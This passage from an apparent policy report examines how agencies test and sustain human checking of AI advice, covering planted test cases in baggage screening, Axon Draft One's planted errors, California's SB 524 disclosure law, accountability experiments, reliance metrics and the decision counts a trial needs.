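However, scoring an officer fairly takes many test cases. Buser and colleagues calculated that about 100 images per officer were enough for a rough comparison when the inserted threats were still fairly hard to spot. They recommend a more reliable score before an employer imposes consequences such as compulsory retraining, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. In the last half-year, more than 80% of officers had seen too few images for a score that reliable. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalize staff for their scores.

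Emergency centers would have trouble collecting this many cases. The Copenhagen center displayed about five cardiac-arrest alerts a day, or roughly 900 in six months. If it had 50 dispatchers and gave each 100 fake alerts in that time, the fakes would outnumber the real alerts by more than five to one. A center could instead pool its dispatchers' results to judge a whole shift or a new screen design, which takes far fewer cases per person.

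The other obstacle is safety. An airport can remove the fictional gun and show the bag again, which takes a few seconds. A fake alert during a live call could distract the call-taker from a real patient. Test cases are safer in recorded calls, stored camera footage and draft reports.

### Whether test cases make people find more

Test cases could improve detection as well as measure it, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half did. Research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* suggests this is because people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare. Similarly, an operator whose software is nearly always right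 rarely sees an error.

The evidence that test cases solve this problem is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people detect more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It interrupted longer periods of few targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback.

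*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared inserted cases with double screening, in which two people examine each image, and found that sensitivity was no higher with inserted cases. In the airport data, officers' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the pictures.

Extra rewards for finding rare targets seem to help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when these carried a higher reward than common ones, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

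For emergency centers, the most promising version is probably a short practice session before a shift, in which the tool gives many wrong recommendations and operators get immediate feedback. Operators will probably reject more good advice afterward, which could cancel the benefit if the tool is usually right.

### Scoring more than the errors that operators catch

Even realistic-looking test cases can give misleading scores. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), planted errors measure only how well people detect the types of error that someone thought to plant. For example, a call-taker who catches every cardiac arrest planted as a test may still overlook a wrong address.

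Gan and Gan also recommend counting false alarms, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They use a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the two rates:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good advice rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Suppose one operator catches 90% of planted errors but also rejects half of the good advice, which gives a d′ of 1.28. A second operator catches 70% of the errors and rejects 5% of the good advice, which gives a d′ of about 2.17. A manager who looks only at errors caught would reward the first. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the first operator would catch nine errors in every 100 decisions but reject 45 good recommendations, while the second would catch seven errors and reject four or five good recommendations.

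Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms in the airport data because officers also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a bottle that is too large. An emergency center that tests people on recorded calls could avoid this problem by including calls on which the advice was correct.

Operators may also learn to spot the test cases. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 X-ray images to 83 airport security officers. About one inserted threat in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Officers found the badly aligned threats more easily, but the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without these flaws.

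More seriously, feedback can mislead officers who see threats only in tests. Buser and colleagues warn that these officers may assume a bag is safe once the software confirms it contains no fictional threat. The airport's covert tests reduce this risk because no message reveals that they are tests.

### Planted errors in AI-drafted police reports

Police departments can now buy software that plants errors in official documents. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's recording into a draft report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several features meant to make officers read the draft:

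| Feature | How it works | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Bracketed gaps mark missing details, and the officer can't submit the report until they are gone | Always on |
| Obvious errors | Absurd sentences appear in the draft, and the officer must remove them before submitting | The department |
| Minimum changes | The officer must change 10% to 40% of the words, or sees a warning | The department |
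| Signature | The officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report | Always on, but the department can edit the wording |

One of the guide's sample errors describes a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Any officer who reads the draft will notice it, so catching it shows that they read the draft but not that they compared it with what happened. An officer could delete the sentence about squirrels and still miss that the software had attributed a threat to the wrong person.

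More plausible errors, such as a wrong street or car color, would be a better test. The software already blocks submission until the officer has removed every planted error, so in principle none would reach the final report. But officers could click "submit" just to find out whether any were left, so a department would need to record how many they missed on the first attempt. A believable false detail might also affect an officer's memory of the event, which is a strong reason to plant such errors only in training reports.

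Placeholders work differently because they mark where an officer should add information that the audio doesn't contain. To describe what a suspect was wearing, for example, the officer has to remember it or look at the video, so filling in the gap requires independent evidence. But officers can delete the placeholder and write nothing, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out in a July 2025 investigation.

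It is unclear how many departments switch on the planted errors. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organization, quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that the feature was getting "not-great feedback" from agencies. This is understandable, since departments buy the software to save time and finding the errors uses up some of it. The agencies' reaction also resembles the earlier finding that people dislike the forcing designs that help them most. However, nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors make police reports more accurate.

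The safeguards can also fail technically. EFF found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers bypass them at least three times.

### What disclosure laws require

SB 524, a California law on AI-written police reports signed on October 10, 2025, requires departments to disclose on the report that they used AI. The officer must sign to verify that they have read the report and that its facts are correct, according to EFF's *Tell Governor Newsom*. Departments must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report.

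According to the law firm LCW's summary, *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, the software must keep an audit trail showing who used AI, who made changes, and which video footage the AI used. An AI draft doesn't count as an officer's statement for legal purposes. Departments had to adopt a policy by January 1, 2026.

Whether California was the first state to require this kind of public disclosure may depend on which requirement one counts. An Associated Press story carried in Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls it the first, but EFF had already named Utah as passing laws on the subject.

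The most important part of the California law for checking is the requirement to keep AI drafts, because supervisors can compare them with the final reports and see whether an officer ever makes substantive changes. A disclosure shows a defense lawyer that AI helped write the report, but not which sentences the officer corrected.

When EFF investigated, Draft One didn't keep the original draft of a report. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon has since added an option to keep the original, but it is off by default. Departments outside California may therefore still have no original to compare with the final report, unless their own state's law or policy requires them to keep it.

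### How people can earn a reward without checking

A reward encourages whatever the employer measures, and operators can usually find an easier way to produce it than checking. For example, a manager who worries that dispatchers accept everything might require them to override 10% of recommendations. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect dispatcher has to reject five good recommendations in every 100 to meet the quota. One who catches only half of the errors has to reject seven or eight good ones. Dispatchers who are short of their quota near the end of a shift will probably override recommendations on calls where nobody is likely to notice.

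Lawmakers could create a milder version of the same incentive. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act may encourage companies to design systems that push people to overcorrect, because it singles out automation bias. An unusually low override rate is still worth investigating, but it shouldn't count against anyone until a reviewer has looked at the cases.

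Axon's minimum-change setting is effectively an override quota for text. With a 10% threshold, an officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Axon says that moving or deleting a sentence counts as a change. An officer can therefore meet the requirement without correcting any errors, and has to alter even an accurate draft.

| Reward for | How to earn it without checking | What makes that harder |
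|---|---|---|
| Fast call handling | Accept the suggested category | Leave recorded checks out of the time, and review a random sample of calls |
| A set number of overrides | Reject good advice on minor cases | Count correct and mistaken overrides separately |
| Catching planted errors | Reject everything, or learn what the plants look like | Include correct advice, and replace the easiest plants |
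| Editing a draft | Move or delete sentences | Compare a sample of final reports with the recordings |
| Few bad outcomes | Choose whatever is easiest to defend | Review decisions that turned out well too |

Agencies can also game their own targets. Utah's minimum standards for 911 centers, published by the Utah Communications Authority (UCA), include the same 15-second target as NENA's. They also forbid centers to manipulate call counts, for example by having staff make non-emergency calls to 911. Answering such calls quickly would raise the share of calls a center answers within 15 seconds.

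A call-taker who is running late could also misuse the time exemption suggested earlier for recorded checks by clicking "checking" just to stop the clock. To prevent this, the exemption would have to apply only when the call-taker asked the caller a question and entered the answer.

### Experiments on accountability

Agencies can also make operators explain their decisions. The psychologists who named automation bias studied this in simulated flights. In the basic task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

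Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though the gauges or the map contradicted each one. On average, they thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, and they still didn't check them. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it.

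Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability in 2000, also with students in a simulated flight. They held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for narrower parts of the task, such as response speed, or for nothing. The students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for narrower parts of the task didn't bring the same benefit, so centers that hold call-takers accountable mainly for speed may not see it either.

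The effect of accountability on professionals was less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable. The instruction had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for every flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

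In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more mistakes, but only when they weren't held accountable. This suggests accountability is most useful when a tool is often wrong.

Accountability can also have side effects. *Do the Right Thing* tested managers who were given market research to help them make predictions. Managers who were held accountable paid close attention to the research and, when it was uninformative, relied more on their own judgment, which is close to appropriate reliance. But accountability also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

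### Judging the decision or its result

Supervisors can judge operators by how their decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or require them to justify how they decided (process accountability). A call-taker who asks about breathing, gets a clear yes and dismisses an alert has followed a sound process, even if the caller was mistaken and the patient dies. A colleague who accepts an alert without listening may get a good outcome by luck.

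When errors are rare, a supervisor can learn very little from outcomes about how carefully an individual operator checks. Suppose a bad outcome follows 2% of decisions when operators accept advice carelessly and 1% when they check it carefully. The supervisor would need about 2,300 decisions from each of two operators to have a good chance of telling them apart. Long before then, one of them will have had a bad case and the supervisor will have drawn a conclusion from it. Judging outcomes still seems fairer to the public, which cares about results rather than paperwork, and it leaves operators free to use methods that no protocol describes.

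Holding operators accountable for outcomes also adds to the earlier worry that fear of blame pushes them to follow the software's advice. If a patient dies, a dispatcher who followed the software's recommendation can cite it in their defense, but one who overrode it has no such defense.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that it promotes self-critical thinking mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and process, and has views that people can't guess. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to go along with it. If a fire chief has publicly praised a new tool, staff who must justify their decisions to that chief have a reason to agree with the tool.

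Process reviews can become a formality, with operators writing "considered all available information" after every decision. A reviewer could ask a question that is harder to answer with a stock phrase, such as "What information did you have about this call that the software didn't?" As with written reasons, reviewers should sample acceptances as well as overrides.

### What a signature is worth

Many agencies rely on a simpler form of accountability, in which the operator signs to confirm that they checked the AI's work. Critics argue that this shifts blame to the operator without improving the check. The operator usually has little time and didn't choose the software, but their name is on the document. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, much as the front of a car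 absorbs a crash. Axon's audit log lends some support to this criticism, since it records the officer's signature as a "liability disclosure."

The case of Angela Lipps shows how responsibility can also be lost when several organizations are involved. According to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota after facial recognition software selected her as a match. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

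The software's maker said that trained professionals must independently corroborate a match. West Fargo police admitted to "a few errors," including relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools. Both statements are reasonable, but they leave it unclear whose job it was to call Lipps's bank or employer. Requiring a signature on the match would have identified someone to blame, but it would not have made the call more likely unless the signer also had to record the result on the form.

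Defenders of signatures reasonably reply that reports without a responsible author would be worse. A court can cross-examine an officer who signed a report, but not the software. The signature also gives officers a personal reason to read the draft, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's results suggest that some people check more when they must answer for accuracy. EFF's complaint about Draft One was that officers could too easily escape blame by claiming that the AI had written a false sentence. Some prosecutors reject AI-assisted reports even when an officer has signed them. The office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not take AI-assisted narratives at all.

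Both complaints about blame arise because, without the original draft, an officer can wrongly blame the software and a department can wrongly blame the officer. Keeping both versions, as California requires, makes the officer's signature more meaningful because someone can compare the signed report with the original draft. But it won't deter careless signing unless supervisors make that comparison for some reports.

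The wording of the statement an officer signs also matters. In Axon's standard statement, the officer affirms that they reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. That is hard to disprove, and the officer's recollection may already have shifted toward the draft. A statement such as "I compared every quotation with the recording" describes a specific check, which a supervisor could verify by seeing whether the officer had opened the recording. The department would first need to ensure that the officer has access to it. By default, a newly created user role in Axon's system lets users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play recordings.

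## How to test a design, and whether results carry over to trained operators

Most of the designs described so far reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so an agency has to test whether a new screen or rule helps its own staff. The results will be misleading if the agency measures the wrong things.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software records it automatically. Suppose three centers each use the same tool for 1,000 two-option decisions, and the tool is wrong 100 times.

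| | Center A | Center B | Center C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Overrides of right advice | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Overreliance | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 1.1% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 980 | 820 | 900 |

Centers A and B have the same override rate, but B makes nine times as many mistakes. C also makes fewer mistakes than B, although nobody at C ever disagrees with the tool and a manager would probably worry about it most.

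A test therefore needs to report both the share of wrong advice that operators follow (overreliance) and the share of right advice that they reject (underreliance). Researchers often report only one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies selected because they measured appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, though ten used a newer pair of measures that covers both kinds of mistake.

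Asking operators how much they trust the tool is no substitute for testing whether they check its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Separating the advice from the operator's own mistakes

An operator who accepts wrong advice may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. The newer measures deal with this by comparing the final decision with the operator's first judgment:

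- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the first judgment was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the operator switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the operator kept the right answer.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians, including surgeons and physicians, from six US health systems to judge 12 simulated cases of injured children. Each case was a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the report to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. In six cases, a simulated AI displayed a recommendation on each question as the report ended, and a quarter of these recommendations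 were deliberately wrong. Clinicians could answer at any time before the deadline and change their answers, so the researchers could see who had decided before the advice appeared.

Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the wrong answer in 34 of them (48%). Counting all 34 as overreliance would overstate it, because in 26 of them the clinicians had already chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In 31 decisions, they started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. They kept the right answer in 29 of those, which gives a relative self-reliance of 94%.

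The clinicians were much less willing to accept correct advice. In 66 decisions, they started with the wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, but they switched in only 15 (23%). These numbers are small and come from deliberately difficult cases. But an agency that saw only the 48% figure might add a step to make clinicians more skeptical, when their main problem was ignoring good advice.

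The drawback of the newer measures is that someone has to record a first judgment. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review asked people to decide before they saw the advice, which is itself a forcing design, so their results may not apply to an alert that appears without warning. An agency can avoid asking for a first judgment by including a group that gets no advice, whose error rate shows how many of the mistakes would have happened anyway.

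### Checking, time and differences between callers

Neither measure shows whether the operator checked anything. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) treats cross-checking a recommendation as a third option alongside following and rejecting it. A test could record cross-checking directly, for example by logging whether a dispatcher played the relevant part of a call before accepting the advice.

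Drafts need a different measure because nobody accepts or rejects them as a whole. In the programming study described earlier, Padmakumar and colleagues asked developers ten questions about how their own finished code worked. Those who had handed more of the work to AI generally knew less about their code, although some who had used AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks did well. A police department could ask officers a few factual questions about a report they have just signed.

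Testers should measure decision time from the moment the advice appears and record whether the operator saw it. In 134 of 408 decisions in the trauma experiment, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. A test that ignored this would underestimate the advice's effect on people who see it.

What happens to the patient or suspect matters most, but deaths and wrongful arrests are usually too rare to show which of two screen designs works better. A more practical measure is whether the dispatch center sent the right kind of unit, as long as researchers decide which kind was right without looking at the tool's advice.

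An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose 10% of callers speak through an interpreter. A new screen reduces overreliance from 50% to 38% on other calls but raises it from 50% to 58% on interpreted calls. The overall rate falls to 40%, so the screen looks like an improvement even though it makes decisions worse for people who already have trouble getting help.

### Studying the work before adding AI

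Before testing a screen, an agency needs to decide which part of the job the software should support. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied this at the Welsh ambulance service's control center in Cwmbran. From nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, two staff, usually a critical-care clinician and an experienced allocator, pick out an average of 15 incidents that need a specialist team. A researcher spent more than 50 hours at the center, where no AI tool was in use, and then recorded the pair's interactions for another 22 hours.

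The team decides whether to open a call, whether to seek more information from the scene, and whether to send a specialist team. The first decision is the hardest to make thoroughly. The list may hold 250 calls at a busy time, fewer than 50 fit on the screen, and calls change position as new information arrives. The two staff members also talk to each other or to someone else about every two minutes. Wilson and colleagues conclude that software could help most with deciding which calls to open.

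The center had already tried something similar without AI. Call-takers could flag calls that might interest the specialist team, but they flagged many unsuitable ones and missed many suitable ones. The flags created extra work with no apparent benefit, and the center eventually removed them.

Rare cases would cause the same problem for AI. If software caught 90% of the 15 suitable incidents each day and had a specificity of 95%, it would flag about 13 or 14 of them along with 99 unsuitable calls. A test would also have to include calls that nobody opened. Staff who came to rely on the flags might skip an unflagged call from someone critically injured, and the log would show no override or wrong acceptance.

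*A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making* applies a similar method to police call handling. It recommends finding out which mental effort improves decisions before using AI to reduce it. For example, typing a summary may slow a call-taker down but also help them notice that the caller's story is inconsistent. If so, replacing the typing with a transcript could make the call-taker worse at judging the AI's advice.

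### From silent running to live use

The safest first test is to run the software on real calls and save its advice without showing it to operators. After a few months, the agency can estimate how often the tool is wrong, whether it makes more errors for some groups of callers, and how often its advice would have given operators new information. This test can't show how operators will respond to the advice.

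The agency also needs to know which advice was right, and even experts may disagree about that. While preparing the trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians review patients' records to determine who had needed blood, and dropped four cases because the physicians disagreed. Dropping them made the answers more reliable, but it also removed some of the cases in which advice would be hardest to judge.

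Next, operators can work through recorded calls in a simulation that deliberately includes errors, preferably ones the tool made while running silently. Nobody gets hurt if an operator accepts a mistake, and the agency can compare several screen designs on the same calls. The trauma experiment compared three conditions in this way. Clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations and a summary of the patient's information as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98).

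Judging from the log, the recommendations seem to account for only part of the gain in accuracy. The two AI displays were the same until the spoken report ended, yet the final answers that clinicians chose before then were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% of the time when it was not. Some of this gap could arise because clinicians later corrected wrong answers, which removed those answers from the count, but chance may also have contributed.

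If a design does well in simulation, the agency can test it on live calls in a randomized trial. Randomizing by call gives the most precise comparison, but operators may carry habits from one screen to the other, as they could have in the Copenhagen trial. Randomizing by shift or operator reduces this problem but requires more data. The analysis should include false alerts, which the Copenhagen trial excluded from its main comparison.

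Testing should continue after launch, because operators may get used to a warning or a question and stop reading it. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance over time. An agency could repeat the simulation with new calls every few months, or continue to withhold the advice on a small random share of low-risk decisions. It should also repeat the test after a software update.

### How many decisions a trial needs

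Overreliance is hard to measure with an accurate tool because only wrong advice can reveal it. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. Suppose a dispatch center wants to detect a similar improvement. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if the design has no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (known as 80% power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two overreliance rates, the number of wrong-advice decisions it needs in each group is about:

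n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Here n = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2496) / 0.0256 = 147. If the tool is wrong once in 20 decisions, the center needs 20 × 147, or 2,940, decisions in each group.

This treats every decision as independent, but some operators accept almost everything and others are skeptical by habit. Ten decisions by one person give less information than ten decisions by ten people. If each operator is assigned to one design, the center should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions per operator and ρ measures how similar one operator's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9.

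| Trial | Wrong-advice decisions per group | All decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 64% to 48%, tool wrong 5% of the time | 147 | 2,940 |
| Same, with ten wrong-advice decisions per operator | about 280 | about 5,600 |
| Fall from 64% to 56%, independent decisions | about 584 | about 11,700 |
| Fall from 64% to 48%, simulation with 25% errors | 147 | 588 |

The second row requires 28 operators in each group, more than many centers employ. A center could have each operator use both designs on different shifts, which needs fewer people but brings back the problem of habits carrying over. Several centers could also run the trial together.

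A simulation needs far fewer decisions because researchers can choose the error rate. Mastrianni and colleagues set it at 25% to produce enough wrong advice without making clinicians distrust the system. But operators may check a tool that is wrong one time in four much more carefully than one that is wrong one time in 20, so a simulation may underestimate overreliance in real use.

Differences between types of callers are even harder to detect. If interpreted calls make up 10% of the total, measuring the same improvement on those calls alone takes ten times as many decisions, or 29,400 in each group. When most alerts are false, overreliance is quicker to measure than underreliance because wrong alerts are common and correct ones are scarce.

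### Experiments with Dutch police and civil servants

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested people without relevant expertise, many of them paid online workers. In the wider research, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) is an exception that tested 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and decided where to go to help cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations.

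The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location most would consider sensible. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to escape by highway in a fast car. The AI recommended the expected location in some cases and the other location in the rest, with or without a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

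| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched their own judgment, and explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that police are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, than to automation bias. If so, officers could catch errors that conflict with their experience but would miss those that match their prejudices, and even a fairer system might not change their minds.

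The results support a weaker version of this conclusion. Officers rated advice that went against their usual judgment almost 5 out of 7, so they didn't dismiss it. The main tests linked advice that matched their judgment to trust, and trust to decisions, but did not directly compare how often officers followed matching and mismatching advice. Neither location was objectively right, so the experiment can't show whether officers relied on the AI too much or too little. The analysis also left out a group that received no AI advice. The officers answered an online survey with no time pressure and saw at most three recommendations, so the experiment can't show what happens on a busy shift or after a year of mostly good advice.

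An experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and lay people is consistent with the finding about explanations. Explanations that combined text and visuals raised the former officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

Selten and colleagues compare their results with three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. Participants in the Netherlands assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged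 to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not favor the algorithm either, but this time the teachers' ethnic background made no clear difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants may have been unusually alert to bias because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. If that explanation is right, the result may not last or apply in other countries.

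These experiments also define automation bias narrowly, as following an algorithm's advice more than a human's. A civil servant who accepts bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias by this definition but would still over-rely on the tool.

### What expertise changes

Experts might rely on AI less simply because they are more confident. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The next table compares working alone with seeing the AI's answer, without an explanation, on similar questions.

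| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on such questions without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |

The tutors were less likely than the online participants to follow wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that the tutors answered incorrectly about 21% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 13% for the online participants. The AI therefore barely improved the tutors' overall accuracy.

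The last row shows why it helps to include a group without advice. The tutors' apparent overreliance was 66%, but they would have got more than half of these questions wrong without the AI. The AI's wrong answers added about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants.

However, without AI, the tutors did no better than the online participants, and their average age was only 22. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people have training and perhaps more confidence, but no measurable advantage in skill. An experienced dispatcher who can hear signs of a cardiac arrest that others miss may have good reason to override the software more often.

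The trauma experiment provides only weak evidence about this. Clinicians still in training were not significantly less accurate than those who had finished. The odds of a correct decision were 2.22 times as high for critical-care physicians as for emergency physicians, but the analysis included only four critical-care physicians, so the difference may reflect those individuals more than their specialty.

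### Training, stakes and habituation

Researchers have tested the effects of training less than those of experience. None of the experiments with professionals compared staff who had practiced catching a tool's errors with staff who had not, and then followed both groups in live work. Chen and Ma have put their AI training system into regular use at Nashville's emergency center, but they leave its effects on live calls and staff retention to future evaluations. They list appropriate reliance on AI among the skills that training should develop, so adding seeded errors to simulated calls would be a natural next step.

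Live trials have real stakes, but researchers can't ethically vary them, so these trials don't show how much stakes affect checking. The best evidence on this comes from the Nairobi experiment with very high bonuses, but its participants were students who stood to gain money, not professionals with lives at stake. In a simulation, call-takers know that no patient will die. They may check less because nothing is at risk, or more because someone is watching.

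Habituation has been studied least, although it may matter most for a tool that operators use on every shift. The Swedish dispatch trial lasted long enough to study it, but the results were inconclusive. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. By that reasoning, police officers who are skeptical of their first AI tool could become overreliant as it improves. An experiment in the first month would not detect that change.
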